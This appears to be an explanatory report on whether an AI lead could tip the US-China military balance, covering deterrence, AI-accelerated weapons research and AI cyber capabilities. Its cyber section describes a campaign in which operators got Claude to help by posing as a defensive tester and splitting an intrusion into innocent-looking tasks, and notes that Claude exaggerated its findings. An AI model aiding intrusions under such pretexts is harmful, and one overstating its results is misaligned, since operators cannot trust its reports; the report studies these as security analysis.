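# Advanced AI in weapons research and cyberattack: the US-China race and the risk of war

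## Why do people think an AI lead could decide a contest between the United States and China?

People who study the risk of war between the United States and China worry about two possible uses of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It could help a state design weapons faster, and it could help a state break into an opponent's computer networks at a speed and scale that human hackers can't match, perhaps without leaving clear evidence of who did it. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so people worry about whether the two could still deter each other at all, as well as about who would win a future battle.

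*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, gives a concrete version of this worry. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. By August 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems do most of the company's research, and defense officials in Washington are asking questions that sounded hypothetical a year before: whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence, and whether it could be so good at cyberwarfare that a six-month lead would leave an opponent blind and defenseless.

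The officials in AI 2027 are invented. Its writers published the scenario in April 2025 as their best guess, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They thought the forecast up to the end of 2026 was much better grounded than the rest, and that progress through 2027 might be up to about five times slower or faster than they described. They later added that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

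Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since September 2026, the US government has used "super intelligence" more broadly, as its name for all AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

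The story's August crisis depends on several assumptions. China has about 10 percent of the world's computing power for AI, compared with 20 percent for OpenBrain alone and 70 percent for all American companies. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, the United States responds with cyberattacks that achieve little, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. DeepCent's AI systems make its research 10 times faster, while OpenBrain's make its research 25 times faster, so the gap looks more likely to grow than to close.

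The White House then considers seizing the data centers of lagging American companies and giving them to OpenBrain. It also asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centers with conventional weapons as a last resort. In Beijing, doves suggest another attempt at theft, while hawks want action against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC still supplies more than 80 percent of American AI chips. Diplomats in Washington outline an arms control treaty. China is more interested in one because it fears losing, but its overtures fail because most American officials would rather extend their lead.

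### What a lead would have to overturn

The officials' question about deterrence rests on what strategists call mutual vulnerability, in which each government has to leave the other able to destroy its cities. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. An opponent might try to prevent retaliation with a counterforce strike, which aims to destroy nuclear forces before anyone can use them, but striking makes no sense if enough weapons would survive to devastate the attacker. Retaliation also depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. When both sides have forces and NC3 that would survive an attack, neither gains by striking first, even in a crisis. This condition is called strategic stability. An AI system that could find hidden missiles or disable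 NC3 would threaten it even if the system's owner had no intention of attacking.

Wars can also begin while both sides' arsenals are still safe. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. A state launches a preventive attack because it expects its opponent to be stronger later, perhaps years later, and a preemptive attack because it believes its opponent is about to strike. An American raid on DeepCent's data centers would be preventive, while a Chinese missile launch in response to a warning of incoming American missiles, whether true or false, would be preemptive.

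### Why a few months might matter

Some people think a lead of a few months could be decisive in AI, though it wouldn't be in most technologies, because AI can do AI research. They argue that a company with better models does research faster and so gets even better models sooner, while a rival that starts slightly behind falls further behind over time. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI research at one point runs at 25 times the normal pace, so two months of work produces as many new methods as human researchers would have found in about four years. Describing DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, as two months behind therefore understates the gap.

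Real companies have begun using AI to speed up AI research, though it is hard to say by how much. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans supervised that work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't translate directly into speed. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed, but its rate of discovery goes up only fourfold, because experiments need computing power and extra coding brings diminishing returns.

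The argument then extends the speed-up from AI research to military research. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of undersea sensing. If by 2030 AI were making the field advance ten times faster, the following decade would bring a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The newest American missile submarines, which depend on being hard to find, would then face detection methods that would otherwise have arrived long after their planned service lives ended. The tenfold figure is an assumption chosen to show the stakes, and nobody has shown that AI can achieve it in a field that depends on sea trials and hardware.

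Some influential people already treat the lead as nearly decisive. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". In May 2026 Anthropic argued that tighter export controls and a stop to the copying of American models might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with the Chinese companies that such measures would hold back, though the argument may still be right.

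The main objection is that armed forces are slow to adopt new technology. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well forces assimilate it. In mid-2026 the Cipher Brief, a national security news site, called the gap between American and Chinese models effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces need years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. On this view, the winner may be whichever country deploys adequate models fastest. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, extends the objection to AGI. A state that built AGI would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to turn the capability into power.

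This argument seems right for ships, missiles and other things built in factories. It is weaker for cyberattack, where the weapon is software and the force that uses it can be small. It also assumes that the lead stays short. If the research loop is weak, a seven-month lead stays at seven months, which is less time than a military bureaucracy takes to adopt new technology. If the loop is as strong as Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose, the leader could be several generations of technology ahead before the other side has finished adopting the first. Much of the disagreement about AI and military dominance is about how strong the loop is, and no one has yet measured it well enough to settle the question.

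The belief that an AI lead would be decisive can matter even if it is false. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at the RAND Corporation in which participants recommended a US government response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures.

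### How far apart the two countries are

The research group Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The story puts DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, an estimate that has held up well. In the story, the gap narrows to two months only after the theft.

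Stanford University's AI Index, as MeriTalk reported, put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 and found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. A small gap in scores is compatible with a lag of several months, but the finding that the lead changed hands contradicts Epoch AI, so the result depends on which tests are used. More recent scores look worse for China. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compared the leaders on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Not all of that gap is new, because the firm had recently changed its method in a way that put Chinese models somewhat further behind.

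Public releases may also understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the gap to account for this, based on the author's own estimate. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has unreleased models too, and that the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

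The gap in computing power is far larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates from satellite images that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and draws 170 megawatts. The site has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI expects the Huawei site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, but Colossus 2 will also grow.

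ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top US labs have roughly 16 times the computing power of Chinese labs across all their sites, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is six and a half months shorter, which the institute attributes to distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. If that's right, Chinese labs close about half of the expected gap by training on the outputs of models that American companies sell, and the American lead could grow if those companies manage to prevent it.

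A shortage of chips holds China back. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that electricity is of limited use without advanced processors and memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that China has plenty of chips and fully powered data centers standing empty, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns of "enormous" China compute capacity*. Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, though, and empty data centers are at least as good a sign of missing chips as of spare capacity.

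All this favors the United States if the decisive years come soon. *Why America Wins*, a defense of the scenario by the AI Futures Project, accepts that China will be in a strong position if AI research doesn't take off until the 2030s, because it will have had time to build up its chip industry and use its energy.

### Is China racing to AGI?

In the story, China's leader decides in mid-2026 to nationalize AI research and go all out to catch up. The actual evidence for a Chinese drive toward AGI is mixed, and most of it suggests that China's priority is putting AI to wide use. In testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. Chinese scholars describe the policy similarly. In a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development,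 Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Lu contrasts an American path of concentrating resources on ever better models with a Chinese path of spreading AI through factories and public administration.

But Lu still calls this a pathway toward AGI, and the sums are large. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* lists an $8 billion national AI fund in 2025 and a $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure in 2026. It also finds that private firms remain central to Chinese innovation, whereas the project in the story is nationalized. According to The Cipher Brief, American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. But a country could lead in robots, industrial software and military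 drones without building AGI. CNAS considered four readings of the evidence and settled on a middle position: AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

"Race" describes American thinking better than Chinese policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how key members of the Biden administration grew concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

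This is only partly reassuring. In military AI, the competition clearly runs both ways. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that neither government is willing to appear weak and that each tends to answer the other's deployments with its own. A government that has not been racing could still become alarmed and react, perhaps late and in a hurry, if it saw its rival about to pull far ahead.

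### From a lead to a war

A contest of this kind could lead to war in several ways, with different causes. The most familiar is a shift in power. Leaders who expect the other side to become much stronger may decide that it is better to fight now, as hawks in both capitals do in *AI 2027*. They may have to guess how soon the shift will come because, as CNAS notes, AGI might arrive gradually and without outsiders being able to see it.

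A threat to a country's arsenal puts pressure on its leaders even if they have made no long-range calculation. Qi Haotian describes how better AI for finding and striking targets could tempt the stronger side to try to disarm the weaker one. If the weaker side doubts that its nuclear weapons would survive, it may feel that it has to use them before they are destroyed.

A misread cyberattack could start a war that neither government wanted. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns in the same collection that when two powers distrust each other this deeply, one could mistake an incident involving AI for intentional escalation. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, officials may struggle to tell a malfunction from an attack.

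Bad advice from AI in a crisis could make any of these worse. Leaders may rely on AI recommendations that are based on flawed data or that an adversary has manipulated. Qi thinks requiring a human to authorize a launch would not remove this danger, because AI enters military decisions at many earlier points.

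## How much could advanced AI speed up weapons research and development?

An AI lead changes the military balance only if it produces working weapons in useful numbers, and the people who have them know how to use them. Frontier models are already very good at some of the thinking this takes. How much time they could save depends on how much of a weapons program is thinking rather than building, testing and training operators.

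### From a concept to a trained force

A program begins with a concept, when officials decide what a weapon is for and engineers look for a technology that could do the job. AI can speed up the engineers' part because it can read widely and combine ideas from fields whose specialists rarely meet. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, cites research showing that important discoveries in materials came more than 50 percent more slowly on average, and in some cases more than a decade late, when the people who had the relevant knowledge were several acquaintances apart. AI does much less for the officials' part, since a ministry still has to choose between programs and a legislature has to fund them.

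AI can probably help most with design and simulation, where engineers calculate how a shape or material will behave, change it and calculate again. It can set up the calculations, pick the next variant to try, and build an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of a slow simulation. But an emulator is only as accurate as the simulation it copies, and simulations can be wrong in conditions nobody has measured.

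Building a prototype means getting materials, machining parts and assembling them. 3D printing can shorten the wait for some components, and AI can design components to take advantage of it. But better software won't speed up the delivery of components that come from a single supplier or need an exotic material.

Testing slows weapons development because engineers have to wait for a range, a launch vehicle or time on a large laser, and then redesign after a failure. In inertial confinement fusion, a laser or other driver crushes a fuel capsule until its atoms fuse. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) points out that the main American facilities for this research can run only a limited number of experiments, so real data are much scarcer than in many of the fields where people develop scientific AI. Reaching ignition took better lasers, instruments and capsules as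 well as better models. AI can help by picking the most informative tests and analyzing the results quickly. When the thing under test is software, engineers can also rewrite it between trials, though they still have to run the trials. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reported in 2024 that its team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights while preparing AI to fly a modified F-16 in mock dogfights.

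Production can be the longest stage in developing a large weapon. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to an existing warhead typically take a decade. AI can improve schedules and catch defects, but a shipyard also needs steel, dry docks and welders. Even ship design is only beginning to be automated. In China Daily's *Largest shipbuilder exploring automated design* (2026), Gu Yiqing, an engineer at China State Shipbuilding Corporation, says that the company has begun exploring AI for ship design and that preparing its data is "fraught with difficulties".

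Crews then have to learn to operate the weapon, and commanders have to work out how to use it. AI can simulate opponents for crews to train against and large numbers of battles for the people who write doctrine. Units still have to exercise together, though, and officers take time to trust a new system, often for good reason.

Weapons made of software escape many of these delays, because copying a program costs almost nothing.

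### What a faster design stage is worth

Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of a program by a factor *s*, while the rest takes as long as before. If the program used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so the overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In a hypothetical 12-year program, design takes four years, and building and testing take eight. If AI makes design ten times faster, that stage takes about five months and the whole program takes 8.4 years, which is about 1.4 times faster. If building and testing also take half as long, the total falls to 4.4 years, which is 2.7 times faster than the original.

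Once design is ten times faster, halving the time the slow stages take saves four years, far more than any further speed-up in design could. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up in design saves a little over four months.

| Share of the program that AI makes ten times faster | New length of a 12-year program | Overall speed-up | Limit if AI did that share instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 8.4 years | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
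| One half | 6.6 years | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| Three quarters | 3.9 years | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| Nine tenths | 2.3 years | 5.3 times | 10 times |

To field weapons ten times faster, a state would need AI to take over work that now accounts for at least 90 percent of a program's time, even if AI did that work instantly.

The formula treats the stages as a sequence, but in real programs they overlap. It also assumes that faster design doesn't change the amount of testing. A better design might pass after two rounds of tests instead of five, which would save years that the formula counts as part of the slow stages. But AI might lead engineers to unfamiliar designs that need more testing than the old ones did. And the formula measures only how long one program takes. If AI makes design much easier, a state could design a hundred candidates and build the best one, which would give it a better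 weapon even if not much sooner.

### What AI has done in relevant research

The best evidence that AI can speed up the thinking in weapons research comes from work with no direct military purpose. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. The graders first marked several of its answers wrong, but the model was right and had found errors in the human solutions. A weapons program contains many calculations of about this size. But the test problems were well defined, and in a real program somebody has to work out which calculation to do.

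Some AI designs have also worked in laboratory tests. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins, with specialized biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. Tests found evidence of binding across five targets, and about 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a Nature report. That rate is useful when a laboratory can test many designs cheaply. It would be much less useful to a missile program that had to build and fly nine vehicles to find one that worked.

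Fusion research is closer to weapons, since the physics of a fusion capsule overlaps with that of a thermonuclear warhead. *URSA* (2025) describes a research agent, built at Los Alamos, that searched for better capsule designs using a simplified, one-dimensional simulation. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's o1 model, first proposed a design based on the literature and its own knowledge of physics. The researchers then prompted it ten times for a design with a higher yield and kept the best one. They hypothesize that the agent's reasoning made the search more efficient than a conventional statistical method. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, 2025) goes further, describing a team of agents that took a goal in ordinary language, ran a more demanding simulation, built an emulator from the results and adjusted the capsule's shape until it ignited.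 The work involved all three US nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

Both capsules ignited or improved only in simulation. The agents did much of the work of a design stage, but the experiments that would show whether the designs work still have to wait for a laser.

### AI at the American weapons laboratories

The laboratories have used frontier models on classified work since 2025. That August, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, announced that the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network (NNSA, 2025). Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* lists research into the aging of plutonium as one use. In a news report excerpted by van der Weij, Grider described the demand as immediately overwhelming and was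 surprised by how quickly people became "dependent" on the tool. This demand is decent evidence that the models are useful, but it doesn't show how much they speed up weapons development.

Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target, is the closest thing to a finished product. Engineers developed it with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing, and NNSA (2026) credits this combination with getting it from design to flight testing on a "sharply compressed timeline" and at lower cost. The project produced hardware, but it is a proof of concept announced by the agency that built it, and the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of 3D printing. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, the agency's administrator argues for the method but concedes that the development of thermonuclear warheads is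 "measured in years" and that a single, simple solution is unlikely.

Many of the other claims about acceleration are goals. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a fact sheet arguing for more investment, promises faster weapons design, experiments and production. The Genesis Mission, a White House program that links the national laboratories' supercomputers and data, aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. If productivity doubled at every stage of the hypothetical 12-year program, the program would take six years. That would be a very large gain for a defense ministry, but still far less than a tenfold speedup.

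The laboratories have first had to solve problems with data. Commercial models often do badly on questions about nuclear weapons because they never trained on the relevant data, which are secret. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype in which each laboratory trains a shared model on its own classified data and sends the others only the model's updated parameters. Scientific American reports that some older nuclear research survives in handwritten notes and on photographic film. AI could find things in it that people have missed. New data come from experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The need for data may favor the United States, which has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests to China's 45 and so has much more to train a model on.

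The AI boom has also made it harder to find suitable chips for weapons simulations. These simulations need chips that can handle very large and very small numbers without rounding errors, and AI doesn't benefit from that precision in the same way. Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026) reports that a manager at Sandia worries about where the laboratory will get such chips as the big manufacturers design for AI instead. Sandia has been testing processors from an Israeli startup.

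### What is known about Chinese defense research

Evidence about Chinese weapons design is thinner. Wang Yongqing, a lead designer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, which designs fighter jets, said in 2025 that the team was using DeepSeek's AI to help develop advanced warplanes. NDTV, citing the South China Morning Post, quotes Wang as saying that the technology had shown "promising potential", which suggests that it may not have changed much yet. A Reuters investigation, carried by the Jerusalem Post, found about two dozen tenders and patents on using AI in drones to recognize targets and fly in formation. One patent filing, from Beihang University, describes using DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms respond to small, slow aircraft. The filing shows that someone has worked on the idea, but not whether the drones exist.

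The most detailed evidence comes from the procurement notices of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the notices and pull out the main details, then read a large subset themselves. The PLA wanted AI for almost everything to do with sensing and command: recognizing ships in satellite images, combining data from different sensors, planning operations, and controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It showed particular interest in finding American ships and submarines.

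The notices included no major weapons systems. Most had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was experimenting and didn't expect every project to succeed. The notices don't show which projects worked or whether any unit adopted the results, and they exclude classified programs. The study also left out most requests for AI in engineering. The study is therefore better evidence of how the PLA wants to fight than of how quickly China can design a missile.

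A few later notices do concern research. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe one from May 2025 in which a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The laboratory wanted to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which helps engineers hide or detect aircraft. Another notice, from July 2025, was for a server to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which could mean many things, including weapons. Sixteen chips are a tiny fraction of what Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia holds. The May notice suggests a research group trying out a method, but it is little evidence of what larger or secret programs are doing.

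China's armed forces seem to be good at involving civilian companies. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 1,560 organizations in 2,857 AI-related contract awards over the same two years. But many notices require a bidder to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out some of the newest firms. Chinese experts have also worried about poor military data, a lack of high-end sensors, and weak standards and testing. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) found these concerns in a review of 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Better language models don't fix most of these problems, although the articles are at least four years old and the PLA has had time to work on the problems.

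### The case for a sudden jump

In none of these examples did AI bring a weapon into service years early. People who expect a large jump don't claim otherwise, but they argue that AI's contribution could grow very quickly once it passes a certain point. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. The human research workforce grows slowly because it takes decades to raise and train a scientist. Once AI systems do as much research as people do, total research effort could grow as fast as companies can add chips and improve their software. Pruet and colleagues note that Microsoft's chief executive has set a similar goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into the next 25.

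A single discovery could also cause a sudden jump in capability, even without a faster general pace of research. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), presented to a Senate subcommittee, summarizes a paper Mitre wrote with Joel Predd, a colleague at RAND. The first problem is the "wonder weapon", a decisive capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a large advantage. Their example is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's networks that it could disable the enemy's ability to retaliate in kind. Because such a system is software, it avoids the delays of building weapons in factories and shipyards.

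Generous and colleagues give the most concrete account of how such a discovery might happen. They consider technical problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a new mathematical method for breaking codes. Half a dozen experts might produce one promising idea a year, for perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could produce and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At around 30 cents each, the AI's ideas are worth testing even if each is a million times less likely to succeed than the experts' idea. A state with enough computing power could keep searching until it found something, and nobody outside the data center would see the search.

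This argument seems strong for mathematics and software, but it gets weaker as results get harder to check. A computer can verify a method for breaking a code almost at once, whereas a new way of detecting submarines can look excellent in simulation and fail in a noisy sea. Only trials at sea would settle whether it works, and those take far longer than checks on a computer.

The historical examples have a similar limit. Generous and colleagues imagine an analyst in 2010 or 2015 forecasting progress from past trends. At the old rate, predictions of protein structure would not have reached the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain that better hardware alone would not have delivered until 2045. AI also identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, more than a century's worth at the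 previous pace. These surprises are good evidence that progress does not have to be gradual. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that took experimenters decades to work out, and the weather model learned from decades of observations. Many military problems have no comparable data. The 400,000 materials were mostly predictions, and researchers still have to make each one and test whether it is useful.

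AI could also slow science down in some fields. Pruet and colleagues quote Kapoor and Narayanan, who suggest that researchers may stick with a wrong theory for longer if AI makes good predictions from it. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project that effect. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They add that a state that had made one would keep it secret, so the lack of public examples isn't very reassuring.

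### From a capability to military power

Even a discovery that works has to get through a bureaucracy. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026, is meant to speed up that process. According to The Cipher Brief, its premise is that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. The Pentagon merged several overlapping innovation offices into one smaller group. This is sensible in terms of the formula, because faster design does not shorten delays in approval and procurement.

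But the strategy is a statement of intent, and The Cipher Brief reports that Washington trimmed some of the agencies and budgets that would have carried it out. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told the site that the Pentagon's main problem is the gap between a prototype and a system that troops trust. Closing that gap takes clean data, secure networks, clear lines of authority and a lot of work on old equipment. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so they can't go into weapons or field equipment, and an enemy would try to cut the connection early in a war. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a leading supplier, also slows the military down. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified networks, but it refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.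 The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

CNAS expects similar difficulties with AGI, because a state would still have to convert it into power. If an AGI designed a missile that was 10 percent better than the current one but needed a new factory, a navy with a working production line might do better to buy more of the old missiles. New military capabilities are also only one of five ways CNAS thinks AGI could shift the balance. The others are economic growth, influence over information, loss of control over the AI itself, and political effects. A state could gain in one of these ways and lose in another.

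The history of military innovation partly supports CNAS. Mitre, who takes wonder weapons seriously, told the senators that adopting a new technology has usually mattered more than discovering it first. Probasco and colleagues similarly conclude that the American lead in frontier models doesn't mean the American military will put AI to use faster than the PLA.

But the conversion argument has two weak points. First, a sufficiently capable AGI could do much of the converting, such as redesigning a missile to suit an existing factory, writing the software that connects it to old equipment, and preparing the paperwork and training. The remaining delays would come from physical work and from getting people to approve things. Second, governments can remove some of those delays when they are frightened enough, so a peacetime schedule of 12 years is partly a choice. The Manhattan Project, which began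 in 1942, produced a working atomic bomb in about three years by building enormous plants before anyone knew for certain that the weapon would work.

The Manhattan Project took three years with almost unlimited priority, and most of its money went into the plants that produced the explosive material. AI could plausibly cut the usual time for factory-built weapons to a half or perhaps a quarter, if it becomes as capable as its developers expect and governments reorganize around it. A tenfold speedup would probably require automated factories and laboratories on a scale that neither country has. New plants and test flights are hard to hide from satellites, so a rival would have some time to respond, though it would have much less warning of a cyberweapon.

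## What can AI already do in a cyberattack, and does it favour the attacker?

Cyberattack is probably the fastest way to turn an AI lead into a usable weapon. AI agents can already do most of the work of breaking into a computer network and moving through it, but they have shown much less ability to cause lasting damage. Whether attackers gain more than defenders depends largely on who gets the best models first and how quickly network owners fix the vulnerabilities those models find.

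### AI's share of the work in an intrusion

State hackers first find a weakness, such as a mistake in a program or an employee's poor password, and use it to get in. The first machine they reach is rarely the one they want, so they spread through the network, collecting more passwords and permissions. They also try to make sure they can return after the owner fixes the original flaw. Then they steal information or cause disruption. Skilled people used to do nearly all of this themselves, which limited how many targets a government could attack at once.

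In September 2025 Anthropic discovered what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for most of these stages. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them. Human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work.

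The operators' role was mostly to approve when to move from scouting to breaking in, when to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. At that rate, one person could in principle supervise about 25 intrusions at once.

The campaign saved a lot of labor, but little of it was technically new. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available security tools. It got Claude to cooperate by posing as a security company doing defensive tests and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Claude also exaggerated, reporting passwords that didn't work and "discoveries" that were public information, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90 percent figure from the pace and pattern of requests, and it could see only what the group did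 through Claude. If the operators did a lot of work elsewhere, the true share would be lower.

### How good the newest models are

The models in that campaign are now more than a year old. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress by testing models on self-contained hacking tasks and estimating how long each would take a human expert. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of task that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend and came close to the limit of what the test can measure. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more, so it can't measure how well the newest models would do on longer tasks.

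AISI also builds ranges, simulated company networks where an agent has to carry out a multi-step attack. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, The Last Ones. By December two OpenAI models were reliably solving a much harder range, Zero Energy.

| Range | Network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
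| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended, with industrial controls | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, with no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, with no planted route | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

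The Mythos Preview figures are for a later version of the model than the one AISI tested in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated fault cut short.

Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models started without passwords and had to find their own way to take control of the research systems, because the designers had not built one in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest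 run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

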